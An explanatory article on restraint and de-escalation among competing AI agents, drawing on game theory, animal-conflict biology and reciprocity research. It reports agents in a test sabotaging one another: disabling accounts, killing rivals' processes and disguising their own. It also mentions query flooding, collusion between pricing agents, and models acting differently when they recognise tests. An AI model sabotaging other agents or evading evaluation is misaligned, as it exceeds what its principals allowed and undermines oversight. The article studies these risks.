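# Restraint and De-escalation Among Competing AI Agents

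## Escalation, restraint and the games used to study them

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, describes a test in which three software agents were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. They soon took one another for saboteurs, disabled one another's accounts and ran scripts that repeatedly killed the others' work.

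Research on restraint covers what could stop a conflict between competing AI agents or keep it small. This has become a practical question because agents that serve different people now work in the same codebases, markets and networks, often faster than anyone can follow. In this field, an agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing actions over many steps, and its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. According to IEEE's *Multiagent systems*, the study of groups of agents grew out of work on distributed artificial intelligence in the 1980s, when researchers found that problems such as scheduling and electronic commerce did not fit the model of one program solving one task. Agents in a group may have the same interests or opposed ones, but most often they are in a mixed-motive interaction, where their interests partly agree and partly conflict.

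Escalation is a step that increases the harm or force in a conflict, as when a rival overwrites an agent's edits and the agent responds by deleting the rival's files. Restraint means not using a harmful option that is available and would bring an immediate advantage. An agent that leaves a rival's account alone shows no restraint if it lacks the administrator rights to lock the account or would gain nothing by locking it. De-escalation lowers the level of a conflict already under way, through less force, a concession or an agreement to stop. A norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a group expect one another to follow, and a sanction is a penalty that others impose on an agent for breaking a norm or rule. Unlike escalation, restraint mostly leaves no trace in a log, so a researcher has to know what the agent could have done and what it stood to gain.

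### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Conflict is only one way that groups of agents go wrong. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure between agents that have the same goal. The survey describes a simulated driving test in which one language model had been trained on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The test was small and used versions of GPT-3.5, which are now old. But this kind of failure doesn't depend on a weakness in either model, since each convention works well among drivers who share it.

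Conflict arises between agents with different goals. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly, as any outcome of a mixed-motive interaction that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for another. Economists say that such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier. The definition covers war, but it also covers cases where nobody attacks anybody and nothing escalates, such as competition for restaurant tables. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, let its user choose later and cancel the rest. If every assistant did this, diners would find every restaurant fully booked, and restaurants would find half their tables empty.

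Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms their principals or third parties. For example, if two pricing agents stop undercutting each other, they are no longer in conflict, but their customers pay higher prices. Whether people should welcome peace between agents therefore depends on how it affects those outside the agreement.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at modelling one another. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which arise from the agents' goals and which greater ability may make worse.

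### Two games

Game theorists reduce a conflict to the choices open to each side and the payoffs from each combination of choices. For example, two agents, A and B, might send jobs to a shared server. Each can send at a steady pace or flood the queue with requests. The numbers below are invented. They represent jobs completed per minute, with A's listed first.

| | B keeps a steady pace | B floods the queue |
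|---|---|---|
| **A keeps a steady pace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A floods the queue** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who must each decide whether to betray the other. Keeping a steady pace counts as cooperating and flooding as defecting. A player scores 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

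In the table, if B keeps a steady pace, A gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by flooding. If B floods, A gets 0 by keeping a steady pace and 1 by flooding. A therefore does better by flooding whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both flood and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping a steady pace.

Mutual flooding is an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its strategy alone. An agent that returns to a steady pace while the other floods falls from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by flooding. An equilibrium can therefore be stable even though both agents would do better by cooperating. A promise to cooperate is worth little here unless something outside the game changes the payoffs or the agents expect to meet again.

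In Chicken, two drivers head for a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each wants the other to swerve. Defining the game requires only a ranking of the outcomes, not numerical payoffs. Winning is best, then a tie, then backing down alone, and a crash is by far the worst. Biologists use much the same game, which they call hawk–dove, to model animals that contest food or territory.

| | B gives way | B presses on |
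|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | A tie | B wins, A backs down |
| **A presses on** | A wins, B backs down | A crash, the worst result for both |

Here A's best choice depends on what B does. A should press on if B will give way, but should give way if B will certainly press on, because backing down is much less bad than a crash. The table therefore has two equilibria in which each driver makes a definite choice, and in both of them one driver yields and the other presses on. (There is a further equilibrium in which both choose at random, with odds that depend on how good a win is and how bad a crash is.) The difficulty is that each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields.

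In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent has an incentive to defect even when it is sure that the other will too. In chicken, it has an incentive to look as if it will never yield, so that the other yields first. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, which leaves the opponent little choice but to do so. This is a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a promise or threat binding by removing or penalising the alternatives. If both drivers do it, neither can swerve and they crash.

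Much disagreement about restraint is about which of these games a given conflict resembles. If it resembles chicken, each side has a self-interested reason to back down before the crash, but they lack a way to settle who does it. Neither side has such a reason in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

### Agents that learn and agents that read

The experiments on restraint use two rather different kinds of agent.

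In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. Its policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. When the system acts, it receives a number as its reward, and an algorithm makes the actions that earned more than usual a little more probable. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents together, so each agent's environment changes as the others learn.

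Suppose that both agents in the server queue begin by choosing at random between flooding and a steady pace, with equal probability. Flooding then earns 3 on average (half of 5 plus half of 1), and a steady pace earns 1.5 (half of 3 plus half of 0), so both algorithms shift towards flooding. Once both agents flood nearly all the time, each earns about 1, and either would earn about 0 by returning to a steady pace alone. They reach this equilibrium by following the rewards, without any instruction to defect or motive to retaliate. Agents that can remember earlier rounds may learn to do better. Learning alongside other agents is also harder than learning alone because, as Hammond and colleagues note, an agent often can't tell whose action caused a good or bad result.

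A language-model agent, by contrast, is built around a large language model, a program that continues a text piece by piece, based on patterns from an enormous body of human writing and on further training by its developer. Engineers turn the model into an agent by wrapping it in a second program, the scaffolding, which gives it a goal and a list of tools. The scaffolding carries out the commands that the model writes, adds the results to the text and prompts the model for the next step, until the agent finishes or gets stuck. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* follows the AI Village, a long-running project whose agents have a shared goal, memory files, a virtual computer each, and a group chat and email.

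The model usually stays fixed during a task while the text it is given grows, so two agents that run on the same model with similar instructions behave much alike. When Anthropic started 30 such agents at once on a programming project, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. This similarity could be a handicap in the game of chicken, where a settled outcome needs one side to press on and the other to give way, because near-copies in the same situation are apt to make the same move.

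Experiments with learning agents and with language-model agents give different evidence. Learning agents start with no habits, so their behaviour shows what agents learn from a given set of rewards. Language-model agents already have habits from human writing and from their developers, so a test shows how well those habits persist when the agents' interests conflict.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns against reading much into language models that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The games are far simpler than real deployments, the models have probably seen them in training, and a change of wording can alter how they play. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. The foundation also argues that current agents are not very strategic, so apparent cooperation may be mere incompetence at pursuing a goal. The other objections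 still stand, but this one is now less convincing because the agents in Anthropic's code-migration test pursued incompatible goals for hours and disguised their own processes to do it.

### Why well-behaved agents can make a bad group

Most work on AI safety studies whether a single system is aligned, meaning that it acts according to its principal's values and preferences. Hammond and colleagues argue that alignment in this sense cannot be enough, and that even capable, aligned agents with arbitrarily similar objectives may together produce arbitrarily disastrous outcomes.

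It follows from the tables that aligned agents will come into conflict if their principals want incompatible things, because each agent serves its own principal. Agents may also remove frictions that used to limit such conflict. Few people ever rang every restaurant in town, for example, because it would have taken the whole evening. And a quirk that is harmless in one agent can do great harm when many agents share it. Another Anthropic experiment amounted to the prisoner's dilemma above with more players and real software. Agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and, with no other way to coordinate, set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

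Tests of one agent at a time would miss some of these hazards, which are "entirely absent when agents operate individually", according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that interaction between agents would also make the escalatory effects of cyber-incidents harder to predict and plan for.

Whether an agent that wrecks a colleague's work can be well aligned depends on what "aligned" means. One could argue that it can't, since no sensible principal would approve. Hammond and colleagues use the word to mean loyalty to the principal, but acknowledge that other writers also require the system's conduct to be good. Under the broader definition, the sabotage in the code-migration test was a failure of alignment, and better training might fix it. But that definition helps little with the case of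 the drivers, each of whom followed a good rule, and it may not help with an agent that sees only its own jobs failing. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher quoted in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, thinks that two agents could cause a security incident simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority.

### What could hold agents back

Many things hold people back from fighting, including biological traits that favour cooperation, social norms, and laws backed by institutions. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that AI agents mostly lack equivalents. Proposals differ on what should fill the gap.

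Some theorists expect agents to show restraint out of self-interest, because even the winner of a fight loses something and an agent that will meet its rivals again benefits from staying on good terms with them. Others want developers to train restraint into each agent, so that it holds back even when it would gain from fighting. Advocates of rules and penalties don't trust incentives or character unless someone can detect and punish breaches. Some game theorists propose that agents bind themselves, for example by opening their code or commitments to inspection before they deal with one another. Some engineers and regulators prefer limits that don't depend on the agents at all, such as narrow permissions or the circuit breakers that halt trading on an exchange when prices move too sharply.

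These views can be combined, and in practice they will be, but they rest on different expectations about whether restraint arises when nobody has arranged for it, and whether it lasts. If unarranged restraint is common, many of the proposed mechanisms are precautions against rare cases. If it is rare, leaving agents to work things out is reckless. Even when restraint does arise, a truce between two agents may not survive a bigger prize, a newcomer who never agreed to it, or a last round, when there is no future cooperation left to lose.

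Restraint between competitors can also be a form of collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models in markets where sellers compete on quantity, reports that Idowu and colleagues (2026) catalogued remedies for collusion and listed several open challenges, including a "boundary problem" of telling harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation. The same ability to find a truce that would have prevented the three coding agents' fight would let three sellers settle on a common price.

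## The view that restraint pays: how animals limit fights

Many animals that could cripple a rival don't try to. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) gives some odd examples. In many snake species, the males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together furiously but don't attack an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backwards that two males must kneel with their heads between their knees to fight. The winner of a fight gains mates or territory, so one would expect evolution to favour animals that use their weapons fully.

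Snakes show restraint in fights even though nobody trains them to or punishes them for biting. If self-interest explains this restraint, it might also restrain software agents that have neither good character nor a supervisor.

### Good for the species or good for the snake

Natural selection mostly works on individuals, so restraint is hard to explain as a benefit to the species, though that was once the usual explanation. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz, discussed in *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023), argued that animals limit their aggression towards their own kind so as not to endanger its survival. But in a population of snakes that only wrestle, a snake that bit would win its contests and leave more offspring, so biting would spread even if the species suffered. Once biologists took this problem seriously, animal contests "ceased to illustrate a principle and became,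 instead, a paradox", according to the London Review of Books' *Evolution and Theory of Games*.

Maynard Smith and Price asked whether restraint could benefit the animal that showed it. They simulated contests in which two equally strong animals took turns. On each turn, an animal could use a conventional tactic such as wrestling, use a dangerous one such as biting, or retreat. A dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, who then gave up. A win added 60 points to an animal's score and a serious injury subtracted 100, with small adjustments for scratches and for time saved.

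They ran 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. "Hawk" always used dangerous tactics. "Mouse" never did, and fled from any opponent that did. "Bully" attacked but backed off if the opponent fought back. "Retaliator" fought conventionally unless attacked, then replied in kind. "Prober-Retaliator" behaved much like Retaliator but sometimes tried a dangerous move to see if it could get away with it.

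Restraint can last only if it survives the arrival of a few individuals that behave differently. Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy that does so an evolutionarily stable strategy. A common strategy is stable against a rare one if it does better than the rare one against opponents using the common strategy. If the two do equally well against those opponents, the common strategy must do better than the rare one against opponents using the rare strategy. Otherwise the rare strategy could spread by chance.

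Hawk failed this test. In a population of hawks, a hawk averaged −19.5 points while a mouse, by running away, averaged 19.5. In a population of retaliators, a hawk averaged −18.1 and a retaliator 29. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that restraint benefits an animal because opponents hit back and because an animal that retreats unhurt can compete for a mate later.

Retaliator doesn't quite pass the test either. Mice and retaliators never attack first, so a contest between any two of them is worth 29 to each, and mice can become more common by chance. Once mice exceed 7% of the population, animals gain by probing for them. Other researchers soon found a second stable outcome in the same game, a mixture of hawks and bullies, as Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) acknowledge in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*. Which outcome a species reaches depends on how its ancestors behaved, so self-interest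 can maintain peace in a population even though it couldn't pacify a violent one.

### Hawks, doves and owners

Maynard Smith and Parker also set out the simpler hawk–dove game, which is the game of chicken with numerical payoffs. Two animals contest a resource worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury lowers its payoff by C. A dove displays, and retreats if the other attacks. Rivals are equally strong, so when two hawks or two doves meet, each wins half the time, but only the hawks fight. The table gives the average payoff to the animal on the left, using invented values of V = 4 and C = 10.

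| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

Let p be the share of hawks in the population. A hawk then averages −3p + 4(1 − p), which is 4 − 7p, and a dove averages 2(1 − p), which is 2 − 2p. When hawks are rare, they do better than doves because nearly everyone they meet gives way. At p = 0.1, a hawk averages 3.3 and a dove 1.8. When hawks are common, they keep injuring one another, and at p = 0.7 a hawk loses 0.9 on average while a dove gains 0.6. The population settles where the two averages are equal, so 4 − 7p = 2 − 2p, which gives p = 0.4. In general, p = V/C whenever V is smaller than C.

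At that point hawks and doves both average a payoff of 1.2. Two hawks meet in 16% of contests (0.4 × 0.4), and only those contests end in a fight. The other 84% end in display or retreat, even though no animal in the model cares what happens to its rival. The result is the same if every animal plays hawk at random 40% of the time.

The remaining fights are still a waste, since a population of doves would average 2. Doves can't sustain that average, because a hawk among them would average 4. Following a simple convention would keep the average at 2. Suppose one animal always reaches the resource first and both know which one did. If each follows the rule "fight if owner, yield if intruder", owners get 4, intruders get 0 and nobody fights. An animal that is the owner half the time therefore averages 2.

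A rare hawk in this population gets 4 as owner and averages −3 as intruder, because the owner fights, so its overall average is 0.5. A rare dove gets 2 as owner, because neither side attacks, and 0 as intruder, for an average of 1. Both do worse than animals that follow the convention, which average 2, so neither can spread. The rule needs no outside enforcement, because owners are ready to fight and an intruder who knows this does best to leave.

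The opposite rule, that owners give way to intruders, is just as stable in theory. The cue can be arbitrary as long as both contestants read it the same way. Maynard Smith and Parker expect fights to break out again when contestants have imperfect information about the cue. Something like this may have happened in Anthropic's code-migration test, where each of the three agents could regard itself as the owner.

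It is doubtful whether real animals rely on arbitrary cues. Male speckled wood butterflies perch in patches of sunlight on the forest floor and wait for females. In a field experiment that Leimar and McNamara describe, a researcher netted the owner of a patch, let another male settle there and then released the first. The new owner won every time, as expected if the males were following the convention. But later observers found that an owner who had left for a while usually took his patch back. Owners tend to win contests in many species, but Leimar and McNamara think this is mainly because they are stronger or value the place more. In Grodwohl and Parker (2023), *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Parker admits that he finds the arbitrary convention unlikely as a naturalist, though he can't fault the proof as a theorist.

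This doubt matters less for software, where an engineer can write the convention in. A system can record who opened a file first and show the record to everyone.

### When injury is cheap

These results depend on the harm from an injury (C) being greater than the value of the prize (V). If V stays at 4 but C falls to 3, two hawks who meet average (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5 each, while a dove that meets a hawk still gets 0. Fighting is then the better choice against a hawk (0.5 instead of 0) as well as against a dove (4 instead of 2). This changes the game from chicken to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone fights and averages 0.5, although they could all have had 2 by displaying.

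The ownership convention collapses too. An intruder that fights an owner now averages 0.5, rather than the 0 it gets by leaving. A rare hawk in a population that respects ownership would average 2.25 (half of 4 plus half of 0.5), more than the average of 2 that the others get.

Applying this to AI agents requires an inference, since Maynard Smith and Parker measured payoffs in expected offspring, which software doesn't have. But if a script can restart a stopped process within seconds, or a spare copy can take over, losing a fight does little damage to the agent's task. C is then small, and the model predicts that agents will fight over anything of value and that an ownership rule will fail among them unless trespassing carries some other penalty.

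C may not always be small, since a fight can destroy hours of work or use up a computing budget, and an operator who notices it may shut the agent down. Whether these losses deter the agent depends on the goals its training and instructions have given it. An agent that aims only to finish its task may ignore a computing bill that its principal will have to pay. Designed penalties are one way to make such an agent lose something by fighting.

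### Sizing up a rival

The hawk–dove model treats rivals as equally strong, which Parker thought unrealistic. He had watched male dung flies fight over females, and one male was usually larger or already had the female. Grodwohl and Parker recount how he came to see fighting as a way for animals to find out who is stronger and who has more to gain. If both knew in advance who would win, the weaker would do best to leave at once and avoid injury.

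Displays can supply some of this knowledge. Leimar and McNamara give the example of red deer, whose contests can go from roaring to walking side by side to fighting with antlers. Roaring gives reliable information about a stag's size or strength, so a weaker rival can withdraw before fighting.

Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar turned this idea into a mathematical model, the sequential assessment game. Each exchange between two animals gives them a rough estimate of their relative strength, much as a single measurement gives a rough estimate of an average. Errors tend to cancel out as the exchanges add up. If the estimates are independent, the typical error after four exchanges is half the error after one, and after sixteen it is a quarter. An animal continues the contest as long as it estimates that its chance of winning is good enough, and otherwise gives up.

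A large difference in strength shows up within a few exchanges, so mismatched animals stop fighting early. Evenly matched rivals need many exchanges, so their fights last longest and involve the most effort and risk. The model also predicts that animals start with easy, safe displays that reveal little and move on to harder, riskier ones that reveal more. Contests between male cichlid fish in aquaria broadly matched the model. It assumes that each animal compares itself with its opponent, but critics object that in many species an animal may learn only about its own condition, or only about its opponent's.

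Two copies of one AI model with the same permissions are as evenly matched as rivals can be, so a contest between them may take longer to settle. It would end sooner if their permissions were unequal and each agent could see the other's.

Assessment works only if weak animals can't pass for strong ones. Leimar and McNamara explain that some signals stay honest because a weak animal either can't physically produce a strong animal's signal or would lose more than it gained by doing so. Other cues are easier to fake. Maynard Smith and Parker define bluff as features, such as manes and crests, that make an animal look more formidable than it would prove in a fight. Experimenters have created a similar false cue in funnel-web spiders, which reveal their weight by vibrating the web. Gluing a small lead weight to the back of a likely loser can turn it into the winner.

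Signals of intent are harder to keep honest than signals of strength, since any animal can act as if it will never back down. Maynard Smith and Price noticed that the best reply to a hawk is to retreat at once, so an animal can gain by feigning a wild rage. If too many animals do this, others gain by calling their bluff. The two researchers suggested that a few animals have a rage that can't be faked. A bull elephant in musth, a periodic state of heightened aggression, secretes a dark fluid that runs down his face, and other elephants avoid him. Enquist later argued that bluffing about motivation is also risky, because a half-hearted animal that threatens loudly may provoke an opponent that means to fight. Leimar and McNamara regard threat displays as an unsolved problem for the theory.

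A language-model agent can write "I will not back down" as easily as "I give up", so its opponent has little reason to believe either. A shared record of each agent's permissions would be harder to fake, like a stag's roar, because an agent could not improve its entry just by making claims.

### Rank, policing and repair

Animals that live together don't need to assess each other's strength every time they meet. A pigtailed macaque, a monkey from south-east Asia, acknowledges a more powerful group member by silently baring its teeth. Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006), in *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, explain that within any pair, the same animal always gives this signal. When it signals in a peaceful moment, it concedes in advance contests that it would expect to lose.

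Such concessions are part of a dominance hierarchy, in which known ranks decide who gets food or mates. Animals may fight over rank at first but settle later disputes without fighting. Memory and recognition help build the hierarchy. In many species, winning a contest makes an animal more likely to win the next one, even against a stranger, and losing makes it more likely to lose. Biologists call these winner and loser effects. In some species, animals also learn from watching others fight. Leimar and McNamara describe recent models that reproduce such effects by letting simulated animals learn in a way similar to reinforcement learning. These models make it plausible that artificial learners would form ranks too, if they could recognise and remember one another.

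Powerful animals sometimes stop fights between others. Flack and colleagues studied a captive group of 84 pigtailed macaques in which three of the four adult males did much of this policing. These males often intervened without taking sides, and sometimes ended a fight just by approaching. Once every two weeks for twenty weeks, the researchers shut the three males indoors for ten hours on a randomly chosen day. They observed the group for 78 hours without the males and for 156 hours on ordinary days.

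Removing three animals from a group automatically leaves the others with fewer companions. To allow for this, Flack and colleagues deleted the three males from the records of ordinary days and compared those records with the ones from days when the males were actually gone. The remaining monkeys had fewer grooming and play partners than the males' absence alone could explain. They also spent more of their time near the companions of their companions, so the group became more cliquish.

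*Robustness mechanisms in primate societies* (Flack, Krakauer and de Waal, 2005), a companion paper on the same group, reports that aggression became more frequent and more intense while the males were away, and that monkeys more often joined attacks others had started. No other monkey took over the policing. Yet even on ordinary days, fewer than 20% of fights received an effective intervention, so the males seem to have prevented many fights just by being there. When vets removed a low-ranking female because of illness, her absence had no such effect.

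Fights were also less likely to lead to reconciliation without the policing males. Primatologists use the word for friendly contact between opponents soon after a fight, which they think restores the relationship. On average, 25% of conflicts led to friendly contact among those involved when the policing males were present, compared with 17% when they were absent and the monkeys fought more. Peacemaking after fights seems to have depended partly on the policing that kept fights small.

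This is good evidence that a few individuals can keep a whole group calmer, because the researchers removed them repeatedly and checked the obvious alternative explanations. For example, they found no sign that others were fighting over the vacant ranks. But they studied only one captive group, and each removal lasted less than a day. Over a longer absence, the monkeys might have found new policers or split up. Flack (2005) links easy and effective policing to agreement within the group about who can use force successfully. A monkey that others would challenge could not end a fight by walking up to it. An AI agent that mediates between others would likewise need authority that they accept, or powers from the operator that they can't resist.

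### When there is nothing to save

Some animals fight to the death. Newly emerged honeybee queens do so, although they are probably related, because at most one can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps that emerge in the same fig bite off their rivals' limbs and heads. Enquist and Leimar argued in 1990 that fatal fighting evolves when the present prize is large compared with anything the animal could gain later, as it is for a queen, who has no other colony to go to if she retreats.

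In the hawk–dove model, an animal that risks death has its whole future as C. If that future is worth less than the prize, C falls below V and every animal fights. Hawk also became the best strategy in Maynard Smith and Price's simulation when they gave an unhurt retreat the same penalty as a serious injury, which is the position of an animal with only one battle in its life. Leimar and McNamara go further and argue that the crucial factor in whether animals fight dangerously is how much of their reproductive life lies beyond the present contest, rather than retaliation.

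*Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* adds two conditions that make fights worse: the resource is a single compact, valuable mass, and the competitors can't leave it. Both hold for worms that live and breed inside a single dead insect. A shared codebase can be similar, because agents with incompatible instructions for it can't divide it or do their jobs elsewhere.

An agent whose instance ends with its task also resembles the fig wasp more than the stag, because it has no later contests to stay fit for. Restraint can fail among longer-lived animals too. Grafen (1987) argued in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* that evolution will not make an animal respect a convention under which it always loses, if winning contests is its main way to produce offspring. He called this the desperado effect. By analogy, agents that each arrive first about half the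 time might respect a rule that gives ownership to the first arrival, but an agent that always arrives last might not.

High stakes don't guarantee caution either, because the risk of serious injury restrains an attacker only if the victim can still hit back. When Maynard Smith and Price raised the chance that a single dangerous move would cause serious injury from 10% to 90%, striking first became advantageous and Hawk became stable. They thought that species able to injure each other this easily were probably rare. In software, however, one command can revoke a rival's access before the rival can respond.

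Grodwohl and Parker write that later models and observations have challenged Price's belief that selection usually leads to peaceful settlement. They also write that animals sometimes fight even when it harms them greatly. The theory is better read as an account of when fighting stops being worthwhile. Rivals hold back when they can see who is stronger, when they have a future worth protecting, and when the loser of one contest remains the same recognisable individual in the next.

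Stable identity may be the hardest of these to find among AI agents. A stag keeps the same body after losing a fight, but an agent may restart with no memory of the loss or return under a new account, so that neither it nor its rivals can learn from the contest. Operators could give agents lasting names and a public history of their disputes, but an agent that stops running when its task ends has little reason to protect its reputation.

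## The view that restraint pays: reciprocity between agents that meet again

Two agents that share a server for a month can meet thousands of times, and each can base its behaviour on how the other acted before. Such reciprocity could make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma, where an agent that meets a rival only once does better by defecting.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the server queue. Each of the fourteen programs entered played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random.

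The winner, tit-for-tat, was one of the simplest entries. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport had submitted it. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries. Tit-for-tat won again, even though the designers knew it had won the first.

Tit-for-tat can't beat its opponent in a single match, because it defects only after its opponent has, so it finishes level or at most 5 points behind. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, point out that it won Axelrod's tournaments on total score without outscoring any opponent. Aggressive programs won more of their matches but provoked their opponents, and a program that wins by 2.1 points a round to 1.3 adds less to its total than one that draws at 3 each. Axelrod thought it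 also helped that tit-for-tat punishes at once, stops as soon as the opponent cooperates, and is simple enough for an opponent to work out.

He saw the same pattern in the trenches of the First World War. Where the same units faced each other for months, soldiers on both sides often shelled at predictable hours or aimed to miss, and they answered a real attack with a heavier one. Their generals detested these truces, which they saw as collusion, and broke them up by ordering raids.

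The result doesn't mean tit-for-tat is the best strategy in general, because the best strategy depends on the opponent. A player should always defect against a program that always cooperates, but should never defect against a program that never forgives a defection.

### How likely the next meeting has to be

Reciprocity works only if the future matters enough. Let w be the probability that another round follows the current one. A match then lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average.

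Suppose that an agent's opponent uses permanent retaliation, which means that it cooperates until the agent defects and then defects forever. If the agent always cooperates, it can expect 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). If it defects at once, it gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 1/2, which means the match must last at least two rounds on average.

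Tit-for-tat needs a longer future, because its punishment is so mild. An agent can defect once, take the punishment in the next round and then return to cooperation. It gets 5 and then 0 in those two rounds, instead of 3 and 3. Cooperation is at least as good when 3 + 3w ≥ 5, so w must be at least 2/3, or three rounds on average. (Defecting forever against tit-for-tat pays the same as defecting against permanent retaliation, so a w of 1/2 is enough to deter that.)

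A truce that holds over routine jobs can break when something valuable turns up, because deterring defection for a larger reward requires a higher w. If a single round offers 20 for defecting instead of 5, an agent that defects gains 17 immediately and, under permanent retaliation, loses 2 in each later round. The threat of retaliation then deters it only if w is at least 17/19, or about 0.89.

Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both agents know which round is the last. In that round they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Since nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* follows the standard conclusion, treating mutual defection as the only equilibrium when players know the number of rounds and cooperation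 as feasible when they can't anticipate it. An agent that can tell its task is about to end is in much the same position as a player who knows the last round.

An agent that cares less about later rewards behaves as if w were lower. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore lists how much an agent discounts future rewards, and whether it assumes that reputation will matter, among the properties worth measuring before deployment. AI Safety Book's *Cooperation* warns that AI systems may come to prefer cooperating with one another to cooperating with people, because people take much longer to return a favour.

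### Many stable outcomes, some of them bad

Above these thresholds, cooperation is an equilibrium, but never the only one. According to a result called the folk theorem, when the future matters enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, provided that each player averages more than it could secure against an opponent trying to punish it. In the server queue, this means each agent must average more than 1.

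Suppose that agent A floods the queue every second round while agent B keeps a steady pace, and that each will flood forever if the other departs from this pattern. A averages 4 a round (half of 5 plus half of 3) and B averages 1.5 (half of 0 plus half of 3). A is exploiting B, but if either departed from the pattern, both would soon be flooding every round and getting 1 each. If w is high enough, neither gains by departing alone. Permanent mutual flooding is also an equilibrium.

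Repeated contact makes restraint possible without making it likely. Agents also need a way to reach a good equilibrium, and tit-for-tat's success shows only that a clear and friendly opening move can help.

Reciprocity is harder in larger groups. If twenty agents share a server and one floods it, an agent that floods in reply also punishes the eighteen others who did nothing wrong. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* describes conflicts between individual and collective interests as especially hard to resolve when there are many players and they make errors, because each player has little control over the others.

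### One mistake starts a feud

The derivations above assume that agents always do what they intend. Suppose instead that a software fault makes A flood the queue in round 2 of a match between two tit-for-tat players.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | cooperates | defects by mistake | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| **B** | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

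In round 3, B copies A's mistake while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting and average 2.5 instead of 3. Only another mistake can end this pattern, and it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation. If mistakes are rare but keep happening, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half taking turns defecting and a quarter in mutual defection. Each player then averages 2.25, the same as if both chose every move by tossing a coin.

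B's retaliation doesn't even benefit B when w is above 2/3, which is also where tit-for-tat starts to deter defection. B would get 3 in every later round by forgiving the mistake, whereas its payoff alternates between 5 and 0 if it retaliates. But if B always forgave, A could defect on purpose.

One repair is to forgive some defections. Suppose that B forgives each defection with probability q and the match is very long. If A defects deliberately, it gains 2 points by getting 5 instead of 3. In the next round B retaliates with probability 1 − q, which would lose A 3 points. A gains nothing overall as long as 3(1 − q) ≥ 2, so B can forgive up to one defection in three (q = 1/3) without encouraging more. After a mistake, two players who forgive at this rate retaliate twice on average before one of them forgives. The highest rate that doesn't encourage defection is lower in shorter matches,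 and it falls to zero at w = 2/3.

Generous tit-for-tat has to forgive at random, because an opponent could time its defections to fit a regular pattern. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes the strategy as more evolutionarily stable than strict tit-for-tat when players make errors.

Under contrition, a player that has defected by mistake makes amends by accepting one punishment without retaliating. In the example, B would retaliate in round 3, but A would still cooperate in round 4, and so would B. Contrition can be as strict as tit-for-tat because nobody has to tolerate deliberate defection. But it requires A to know that it was at fault. If B's log wrongly lists A as the source of a burst of traffic, A will see B's punishment as an unprovoked attack, and the feud will begin as before.

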